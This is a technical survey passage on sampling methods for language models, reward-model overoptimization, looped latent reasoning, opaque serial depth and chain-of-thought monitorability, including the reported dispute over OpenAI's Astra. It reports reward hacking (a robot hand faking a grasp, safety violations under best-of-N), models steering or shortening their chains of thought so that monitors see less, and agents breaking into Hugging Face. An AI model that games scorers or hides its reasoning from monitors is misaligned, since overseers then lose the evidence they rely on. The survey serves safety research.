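Here p(y) is the probability that the model generates y, r(y) is the score, and β controls how strongly the score affects the target. The model serves as the prior. If r is the log-likelihood of some data and β is 1, this is Bayes' rule. If r is a learned measure of human preferences, the target is a posterior only in a looser sense.

Importance resampling draws candidates from p, weights each by exp(r/β), and then draws again from this pool, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Weights of the same kind correct DINGO's samples. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the estimate of the target is biased for any finite sample but converges as the sample grows.

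A simple version, soft best-of-N, returns one candidate drawn this way. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the distance between its output distribution and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound on this distance is 0.017 nats with 16 candidates and β = 1. With β = 0.1, the target is much more concentrated, and guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 candidates.

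**Sequential Monte Carlo.** If good answers are rare, most complete drafts are wasted. Sequential Monte Carlo therefore reweights them while they are still unfinished. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes three operations, which the program repeats:

1. Extend every draft by one token.
2. Update each draft's weight by the ratio of the target's probability for that token to the probability with which the program proposed it.
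3. If the effective number of samples falls below a threshold, draw a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights and make the weights equal again.

If four drafts have weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective number of drafts is 1.9, and resampling would make 2.8 copies of the first draft on average. These copies share their opening words, so the final set is less varied. But *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) points out that the final set tends to represent the posterior better than independent drafts do.

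**Markov chain sampling.** Faria and Smith start from one complete answer, choose a random position in it, and let the model rewrite everything after that point. They accept the new version with probability

min(1, exp((new score − old score) / β) × old length / new length)

and otherwise keep the old one. With β = 1 and equal lengths, a version that scores one point lower still has a 37% chance of acceptance. Over many steps, the chain visits answers in proportion to π. It can be slow, because each new version keeps the beginning of the last. For questions with a definite answer, the program then takes a majority vote over the visited versions.

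With all of these methods, more computation brings the samples closer to a fixed target. Faria and Smith show that best-of-N, under strong assumptions, approximates the same formula with a β that shrinks as N grows. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, β is about 0.62 for 16 candidates and 0.32 for 1,000, so the score has about twice as much weight in the larger search. In their tests, the accuracy of best-of-N eventually declined as computation increased, but the accuracy of the Markov chain did not.

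However, a fixed target distribution does not correct the scorer's errors. With β = 1, overrating an answer by 20 points multiplies its weight by about 485 million, and even a perfect sampler will draw that answer in proportion to the inflated weight.

### Experiments with imperfect scorers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI carried out the classic experiment in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers required, so a reward model, a scorer trained on human preferences, took the place of people as the "gold" standard. It had 6 billion parameters. The researchers trained smaller scorers on its judgments, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and used them to select among a language model's answers. The small scorer's rating of the winner kept rising with N, while the gold rating rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold rating followed:

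R = d × (a − b × d)

The gold rating peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at four times the divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the result for N = 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data gave better gold ratings. The size of the language model hardly affected the divergence at which the gold rating peaked.

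Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall in terms of coverage, which measures how readily the network produces good answers. If the ideal answer has a probability of one in ten, the coverage coefficient C is 10, and a higher value is worse. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the quality lost relative to the ideal answer is:

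C/N + ε × √N

The first term falls as the number of candidates grows, because the sample is more likely to contain a good one. The second rises because a larger sample is more likely to include unusual answers, on which the scorer can be badly wrong without much effect on its average error. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum reaches its minimum of 0.19 at about 160 candidates. At 10,000 candidates it is about 1, so the guarantee is worthless. No method can guarantee a loss much below ε × √C, or 0.03 in this example.

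Best-of-N can come close to that limit under a stricter form of coverage, such as when answers are either right or wrong, but not in general. Huang and colleagues reach the limit with a different rule, which weights each answer by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative. The weight grows linearly with the score rather than exponentially, so one overrated answer cannot dominate as easily.

In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the quality of the scorer affected accuracy more than the selection rule did, and the alternative's advantage over best-of-N depended on the scorer. With the weakest of four scorers and 8,192 candidates, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With the largest scorer, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the alternative by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

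Khalaf and colleagues argue that as N grows, the true quality of the highest-scoring of N sampled answers either moves steadily in one direction or reverses exactly once. They state this theorem for any measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the scorer's ranking and those in the top 0.1%. The highest-scoring answer is then good 40% of the time for N = 1, 60% for N = 4, 5% for N = 50 and 99% for N = 5,000. Finding one peak therefore does not show how quality would change at much larger N.

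One practical method is to use a sample of answers with known true ratings to choose the best N, or the best β for soft best-of-N. In one test, where the scorer was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, choosing β this way still improved true ratings by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N from around 50 candidates. The method needs questions for which someone can obtain true ratings, and those may differ from the questions that matter most.

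In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tried to detect unreliable ratings without having the true ratings. They trained a second network to predict the scorer's internal activations on typical answers. When that network predicts badly on a new answer, the program treats the answer as unusual and lowers its score. The table gives percent accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test | Scorer alone | Scorer minus penalty | Penalty alone |
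|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. On two of the three tests, ignoring the scorer and choosing the most typical answer worked best, which reflects the weakness of this scorer more than the strength of the penalty. In a system that proposes scientific theories, the same penalty would count against a correct but unusual theory.

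Training the scorer on more data allows more selection, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates. The highest gold rating achievable by selection grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data. Under this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the peak as much as going from a million to about 11 billion. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL divergence grow only in proportion to log M, because selection beyond that risks exploiting the scorer's errors.

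Such errors can also affect safety directly. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used simulation to test selection among a robot's candidate actions. With a perfect scorer, the robot completed more tasks safely as the number of candidates grew. Adding candidates could cancel that gain and increase safety violations when the scorer had deliberately introduced errors. Soft best-of-N helped in some conditions, but no remedy worked for every kind of error.

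### When selection becomes optimization against the scorer

Best-of-N always optimizes the score to some extent. Choosing one of 16 candidates applies up to 4 bits of optimization, and choosing one of 1,000 applies about 10. If the network draws its candidates without regard to the scorer, the search finds the scorer's errors only by chance.

Selection pressure grows much faster when scores influence what the network generates next. A program that keeps the better of two continuations at each of 100 steps can apply up to 100 bits of selection while generating only 200 continuations. Independent sampling would need about 2^100 drafts to match that. Sequential Monte Carlo with correct weights applies less pressure, because its target distribution limits how far it can favour high scores.

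Training the network on the answers the scorer selects has a similar effect. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta fine-tuned its language model Llama 2 on best-of-N outputs. Five rounds of selecting the best of 16 answers and retraining on the selections could make an answer up to a million times as likely, and the network could learn which features the scorer overrates. Gao and colleagues warn that a network could go further and deliberately manipulate the scorer, though they thought their own models too weak for this. The network would have to search for answers that exploit the scorer, so selecting answers outside the network does not remove the concern about search inside it.

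Whether selection favours hypotheses that influence their readers depends first on what the scorer measures. Scorers trained on human preferences reward whatever impresses the judges. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball when it had not. By contrast, a scorer that computes prior times likelihood exactly gives the same score to two theories that have equal priors and fit the data equally well, whatever effect they would have on readers.

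Choosing hypotheses by a learned estimate of fit can still favour persuasive ones by accident. In the example with normal errors, if persuasiveness is unrelated to true fit but has a correlation of 0.3 with the scorer's error, perhaps because the scorer overrates confident wording, the winner is 0.37 standard deviations more persuasive than average with 16 candidates and 0.69 with 1,000. The experiments above graded answers for correctness, safety or the approval of another scorer, so we can't tell from them how large this correlation is in practice. Researchers could measure it by having people rate the persuasiveness of winners at several values of N.

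Choosing the hypothesis that best fits the data also cannot remove a slant that the data do not contradict. If nine out of ten equally good explanations from a network are needlessly alarming, even a perfect scorer will pick an alarming one 90% of the time. Averaging the probabilities would keep the wording from affecting the forecast, but not from appearing in explanations shown to readers.

Scoring hypotheses by their fit to data is no longer neutral once the data include the effects of earlier answers. Best-of-N would then favour the theories behind self-fulfilling forecasts, such as the bank-run forecast discussed earlier, even though nothing in the score explicitly rewards influence. For a system like Scientist AI, the rule against learning from the consequences of its answers must therefore apply to the scorer and its data as well as to the network that proposes the hypotheses.

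## Networks that loop on their hidden states

Looping on the hidden state adds sequential steps, unlike drawing more samples, and those steps produce no text for a person to read. Designs differ in what they feed back and in whether the loop ends with each token or continues from one token to the next.

### Loops within a token

Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a language model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. In this design, called recurrent depth, two layers encode the text, four form a block that runs repeatedly, and two turn the result into a prediction. Each loop takes in the encoded text and the previous loop's output, with random numbers in place of that output on the first loop. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. In training, the researchers drew the number of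 loops at random, averaging 32, and computed gradients through only the last eight.

With one loop, the model failed nearly every problem in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. With 32 loops, it solved between 35% and 42%, depending on how strictly the answers were graded. Scores on easier tests levelled off after fewer loops. But the model was also writing out its working. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu et al., 2025) found that when the model had to answer immediately, it solved only about 5% of the problems, and extra loops helped very little.

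Geiping and colleagues also tracked how the hidden states changed from loop to loop. Most settled at a fixed point, while some, such as those for numerals in mathematics problems, moved in regular orbits. Lu and colleagues mapped the states to their nearest tokens and found little sign that intermediate results appeared in the order of a written solution.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents Ouro, a family of models that loop their whole stack of layers four times. Training scores the prediction after every loop and teaches the model when to stop. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models several times their size on many tests. Accuracy peaked at about the four loops used in training and declined with more. Looping helped the models combine facts but not store more of them. Probes showed the predicted answer still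 changing between loops, so the later loops were not just confirming an early answer.

Much smaller networks use loops to solve puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), has 27 million parameters and two modules, one of which updates its state more often than the other. After training on about 1,000 examples per task, it solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of visual puzzles, found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well in the same loop. Most of the benefit came from refining the answer repeatedly, and the first extra round added 13 percentage points on the visual puzzles.

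The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), has two layers and about 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a separate working state. In each cycle, it updates the working state six times and then revises the answer. It runs three cycles per round for up to 16 rounds, which amounts to at most 672 layers in sequence. TRM solved 87% of the Sudokus, but only 56.5% when gradients covered just the last step of a cycle instead of the whole cycle, so training the early steps to prepare for later ones made a large difference. The current answer decodes into a Sudoku grid, but the working state does not decode into anything recognizable.

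HRM's decoded answers on mazes suggest a search in which it explores several routes at once and then drops the bad ones. But Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell, and that its answers often become correct in one jump. They argue that it guesses among several stable states, some of them wrong, which is a cruder process than the decoded mazes suggest.

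### Loops from one token to the next

In the language models above, the loop ends when the model produces a token. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", continues the loop by feeding the model's final hidden state back as its next input in place of a written word (Hao et al., 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*). Hao and colleagues trained it on examples with written reasoning, replacing the steps one after another with these continuous thoughts and computing gradients through all of them.

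The researchers used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It solved 16.5% of GSM8K problems without intermediate steps, 34.1% with continuous thoughts and 42.9% with written steps. On a task that required finding a route through a network of logical links, its accuracy was 97.0% with continuous thoughts and 77.5% with written steps. When the researchers made the model return to words partway through, it spread its probability over several possible next links. They compare this to a breadth-first search, which explores many routes in parallel. These probabilities show that the hidden state kept several options open, but not how the network compared them.

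A written token carries much less information than a hidden state can. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold up to 64,000 bits. An ordinary transformer discards its top hidden state after choosing a token, although later tokens can still attend to what each layer computed. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes tokens as usual but also feeds the top hidden state back to the bottom of the stack at the next token. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter version that reuses a hidden state from one of the upper layers as memory for the next token. Ordinary text generation already computes this state, so the method needs no additional tokens.

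These models still produce readable text, but late layers can now influence early ones through the hidden state as well as through the text. A calculation can continue in the hidden state for thousands of tokens while the model outputs text about something else.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of how much sequential computation an architecture allows between readable steps. They treat the whole system as one circuit, including any loop that feeds outputs back in, and mark the points that people can read. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could compute any function with a shallow circuit.

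Each gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. Consider a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, for a depth of 2.
2. The second multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the products in pairs over two levels, and again sets negative results to zero. That takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
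3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products, which takes 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. A wider layer adds little, because the depth of a sum grows only with the logarithm of the number of terms.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the same method gives a depth of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 11,662. These figures are upper bounds, because nobody can search all equivalent circuits for the shallowest one.

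The table shows how depth grows with the number of layers L, the number of tokens or continuous thoughts T, and the hidden state's width D. The last column gives the number of layers or recurrent updates on the longest unreadable path when L is 60 and T is 10,000.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes text | L × (log T + log D) | 60 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 10,060 |
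| Transformer with continuous thoughts | About L × T × (log T + log D) | 600,000 |

In a recurrent network, a path can move up one layer or across to the next token, but it cannot return to a lower layer. Coconut's continuous thoughts allow that return, so each thought adds another pass through all the layers. Recurrent depth falls between an ordinary transformer and Coconut in depth, because its loops multiply the depth by a fixed factor, whatever the length of the text. An unreadable memory that persists between queries would make the depth unbounded, which is another reason for Scientist AI's rule against such a memory.

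### Deciding which steps count as readable

The measure depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or considering what training optimized it for. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people probably keeps its ordinary meaning, but heavy training on results could change that.

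A version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published in November 2026 makes the second approach precise. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count an intermediate output as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
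- Nobody has since added new symbols or continuous vectors to the possible outputs.
- Nobody has changed the model to read the output as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its hidden state.

The conditions also prohibit sending gradients through the output during training. They exclude Coconut, blends of several tokens, and the hidden path in a full-bandwidth transformer, even if the text beside it looks clear.

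Developers can calculate this version before training begins, because ordinary training does not affect it. But text still counts as readable under this version even if reinforcement learning has made it incomprehensible. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the depth alongside direct tests of monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing. They also want developers to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a deeper one, because the shallower model might pick up skills it could not have learned by itself, such as hiding messages in its text. They found that depth in open models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

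A study of DiffusionGemma, an open Google model, shows how much the choice matters. The model starts with random tokens and revises all of them together in up to 48 passes. Between passes it keeps the current tokens and a vector for each position. Each vector is the probability-weighted average of the embeddings of possible tokens, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network.

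In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that DiffusionGemma has a depth of at most 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between steps. That is 28.6 times the figure for the matching Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. If people can read what passes between steps, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The larger figure assumes all 48 passes, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16.

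The researchers tested which figure is more realistic by restricting the vectors to either the eight most likely tokens at each position or the tokens with a probability above 3%. Neither restriction lowered scores on tests of programming, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. With the 3% cutoff, most were the final token for that position, a near synonym, or a token that appeared nearby in the final answer. The top-eight lists also contained many meaningless tokens, because late in the process the model often gave its first choice nearly all the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

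Each pass therefore seems to give the next a draft of the answer rather than a private code, and monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. But reading the drafts does not fully explain how one leads to the next. Later words can influence earlier ones, and the model can revise a word without leaving any trace in the final text. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on a design that keeps the vectors close to real tokens, and that extensive training on outcomes could undo it. Sheffield and colleagues' rule against blended tokens also appears to favour the larger figure, so the two teams' standards may lead to different judgements of the same model.

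### What models solve without writing steps

Depth limits what a model can do without text. Researchers test what it actually does within that limit and often summarize the results as a time horizon. This is how long a task takes people when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compares two OpenAI models that had to answer immediately. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of 3.0 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably has one between 15 and 40 minutes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

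| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

The largest gains came on tasks where each step depends on the one before, but Sudoku scores barely improved. Astra scored about 12 points higher on competition mathematics when 500 meaningless counting tokens followed the question, so it can use extra parallel computation too.

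The accuracy figures are more certain than the time horizon. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 tests, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. The analysts therefore added ten imaginary tests lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered their central estimate of the horizon on the short-answer tests from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. They also gave Astra a different prompt from the one used for earlier models. For 80% reliability, the horizon was about a minute and a half.

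The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar figure using only mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it measured 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

Networks can get better at unwritten reasoning without looping. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models which predict ordinary text better also solve more problems without written steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, reports the same relationship and also finds that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. If better prediction improves this ability, an inference network trained to predict as well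 as possible will gain some of it even with a fixed number of layers.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which would make less of its thinking visible. The report cited a person with knowledge of the model's development. Researchers had studied looped transformers for years, but no leading developer was known to have used them in a flagship model.

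Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote it, as Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

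Pachocki replied within hours that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. "Neuralese" is researchers' nickname for reasoning in hidden states instead of words.

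A factor of two rules out the most alarming designs. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could run half of a 100-layer stack three times, but it could not carry a hidden calculation through thousands of tokens. Some critics softened their views after the statement. One researcher quoted in *astra is hard to monitor* had already argued that running a few loops is similar to adding layers, and that only about 100 passes per token would justify alarm.

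However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot turn the ratio into a number or check it. Doubling the depth can also matter a great deal on some tasks. The trend in Merrill and Sabharwal's permutation experiments implies that a 24-layer network can handle lists more than five times as long as a 12-layer one can.

Other critics were more worried about what would follow. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence whenever it chose. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that several experts feared the decision would normalize the technique and that competitors would take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to help set an industry-wide standard.

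The system card, published on 3 September, confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI had one model judge another's behaviour. Astra did worse than Sol when the judge was given only the chain of thought or everything together, but better when it was given only the actions. Most of the decline came from shorter written reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needs. Longer reasoning mostly closed the gap, but it remained on some tests, including one about destructive actions.

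Astra had also become much better at controlling its chain of thought on request, for example by avoiding certain words or writing about something else while still answering correctly. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model with this ability could leave incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought.

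OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes to the architecture had not caused this increase in control. Recurrent depth could still have contributed indirectly, because the same system card reports that control increased along with the ability to work without written steps, and OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve that ability. To test this, outside researchers would need two models that differ only in their loops, and OpenAI has not released such a pair.

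If OpenAI is right that general progress caused most of the decline, avoiding loops will not be enough to keep models readable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Astra's depth was at most double GPT-4's, yet its measured horizon without written steps was nearly nine times Sol's. Limiting depth alone would not have prevented that increase.

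### Unreadable steps and internal optimization

In the Astra tests without written steps, the model solved the problems it was given. Such results show how much reasoning fits between readable steps. A model could use that reasoning for the task or for something else, but nothing in the Astra results shows that this one pursues a hidden objective.

The same is true of the smaller looped networks. Coconut's parallel options and HRM's branching routes are modest evidence that these networks learned to search, but the search is for answers to the puzzles. Looking ahead doesn't require a loop, since Leela does it without one. AlphaFold does loop, but it doesn't show any sign of goals about the world.

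Losing readability is still a problem because it removes evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. If the agents had reasoned in hidden states, investigators would have known what the agents did but had far less information about why. Hidden-state reasoning would also make it harder to tell a harmless model from one with a concealed aim, so the absence of suspicious text would be weaker evidence of safety.

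How a looped network is trained also matters for a system like Scientist AI. OpenAI trained Astra with reinforcement learning, which can reward hidden steps for their effect on the outcome of a task. Consequence-invariant training would remove that incentive from a looped predictor. But if gradients run through the whole loop, as in Coconut, the predictor can still learn long unwritten calculations that improve its accuracy, and a person checking whether those calculations serve any other purpose would have no text to read.

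Designers of an inference network can reduce this problem by limiting what passes between loops. A probability rounded to three decimal places carries about ten bits. If a network received only that number and the original question on each pass, it could carry over almost nothing else, including the reasoning behind the number. A few words per pass would carry more information and could include reasons. DiffusionGemma kept its accuracy when the researchers limited what it passed between loops to a few likely tokens per position, but nobody has shown that a network estimating probabilities about open questions would also keep its accuracy.

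## Reasoning through written statements

A system that passes words rather than hidden states from one step to the next leaves a record that people can read. The words also become part of the calculation, and Bayesian statistics can describe their role.

### Chain of thought as a latent variable

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that helps to explain observed ones, like the sprinkler in the lawn example. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treat a chain of thought as a latent variable. If X is the question, Y the answer and Z the text in between, the probability of the answer is an average over every text that the model might write:

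p(Y | X) = Σ p(Z | X) × p(Y | X, Z), summed over every text Z

Suppose a model has to say whether 391 is prime. Half the time it writes "391 = 17 × 23" and then answers "no" with 99% probability. Otherwise it writes that it can find no factors, and answers "no" with 20% probability. The total probability of the correct answer is 0.495 + 0.10, or about 60%.

Given that the answer is "no", the posterior probability of the text with the factors is 0.495/0.595, or 83%. A model that sampled its reasoning from this posterior would write the useful text more often. This approach helps when writing the text and answering from it are both easier than answering directly.

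A program can easily compute how well a given text fits a question and answer, but sampling texts in proportion to their posterior probability is hard. To choose the first token correctly, the program would have to add up the probabilities of every continuation that leads to the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens.

### Training a model to sample its reasoning

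Hu and colleagues amortize this calculation with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method that trains a network to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. Here the object is a text, and its reward is the probability that the original language model gives to the question, text and answer together. If a text has three times the reward of its shortened version, the network should produce the full text three times as often. The training loss penalizes departures from these ratios.

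Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to produce texts with a high reward, and the model tends to settle on a few of them. In one experiment, a model had to generate random whole numbers up to 100. PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, taught it to give valid numbers, but some still came up far more often than others, because every valid number earned the same reward however often it came up. GFlowNet training made the numbers almost equally frequent, reducing the KL divergence between their distribution and a uniform one from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

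They then trained a 6-billion-parameter model to judge whether sentences from film reviews were objective or subjective. For each sentence, the model wrote ten short reasons and took a majority vote over the resulting answers. With only ten labelled examples, it was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 64.3% for ordinary fine-tuning on the labels. With 50 examples, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better, with 89.7% against 87.7%.

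The gains were larger in arithmetic. The model had to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that accepted only two at a time, so it had to plan the order of the steps. It learned from 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers but no steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (more than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
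| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO produced texts that earned high rewards but were not valid calculator entries. It exploited errors in the language model's probabilities, much as best-of-N exploits a scorer's errors. Hu and colleagues argue that matching the whole distribution makes such errors less damaging. However, they note that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so it does not fix false beliefs or poor calibration.

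A forecaster also has to avoid conditioning on the answer it is predicting. Suppose two explanations are equally likely, and an event has a probability of 90% under one and 10% under the other. The correct forecast is 50%. If the system samples explanations assuming that the event happens, the first explanation gets 90% of the weight and the average forecast becomes 82%. If it assumes that the event does not happen, the average becomes 18%. Hu and colleagues avoid this on new questions by showing the sampler only the question.

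### Explanations at run time

The 2025 Scientist AI paper proposes a similar method for the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues compare a network's immediate answer to human intuition, which is fast but often incoherent and easy to manipulate. They suggest adding a variable-length stage in which the system generates explanations, arguments and proofs before it gives a probability. A GFlowNet would look for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in the prediction.

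The paper separates uncertainty that more computation can reduce from uncertainty due to missing data, and the objective should reward reducing only the first kind. If a network estimates a 50% chance of rain but might have miscalculated by 20 points either way, an explanation that narrows the error to five points is useful. An explanation that moves the forecast to 95% also makes it look more certain, but the new forecast may be wrong.

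Bengio and colleagues also mention that lowering a GFlowNet's "temperature" turns it from a sampler into an approximate optimizer. An explanation with twice the reward of another appears twice as often at a temperature of 1, and 1,024 times as often at 0.1. Designers who lower the temperature to save computation would therefore bring back the selection pressure that sampling was meant to avoid.

Another proposed use is defence against prompts optimized to fool a guardrail. During an attack, the system would generate explanations and synthetic cases around the weak point and revise its probability estimator. This might repair the weakness, but the 2026 safety bound would not automatically cover the revised estimator, just as it does not cover a loop that runs longer than in training.

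### The Explainer

In the 2026 design, the second network, the Explainer, proposes the statements. Bengio and colleagues define it in words: given a query, it samples a small set of relevant statements whose truth is unknown, and it may arrange them in a chain or a graph of causes. The Predictor, which is the network that estimates probabilities, then samples whether each statement is true. The system repeats this with several sets and averages the results. In symbols, the procedure amounts to:

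Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) × Σ Q(y | x, z_k), summed over K draws

Here x is the context, y is the statement in question, and z_k is one set of statements and their sampled truth values.

Suppose the question is whether a regulator will withdraw a new drug within two years. The Predictor's direct estimate is 5%. The Explainer proposes the statement "The drug damages the liver". The Predictor gives this a probability of 20%, and puts the chance of withdrawal at 60% if it is true and 2% if it is false. The average is:

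0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.136

The forecast rises to 13.6%. If the Predictor's probabilities were fully consistent, its direct estimate would already have been 13.6%. The Explainer therefore improves accuracy only where the Predictor's estimates for the parts of a question are more accurate than its estimate for the whole. The paper's example is a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess would.

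A program can compute this average exactly for one statement, but with many statements it has to sample and can miss rare possibilities. If a dangerous mechanism has a probability of one in a thousand, 1,000 draws will miss it about 37% of the time. A guardrail meant to catch rare disasters would do better to calculate the risk separately, assuming the mechanism exists, and multiply that risk by the mechanism's probability.

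Scientist AI's training data distinguish established facts from records of what someone said. One record might be that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. During training, when a query involves such a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself as a statement that may be true or false. This is how the Predictor learns to estimate whether claims are true, not just who is likely to make them.

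### What a biased choice of statements can do

The Predictor supplies every probability in Bayesian averaging, but the Explainer can still influence the answer through its choice of statements whenever the Predictor is inconsistent. Suppose the Explainer had instead proposed "The trials were large enough to detect liver damage". The Predictor might give this a probability of 90%, and put the chance of withdrawal at 3% if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The forecast would be 3.7%. A guardrail with a limit of 10% would block the drug after the first explanation and approve it after the second.

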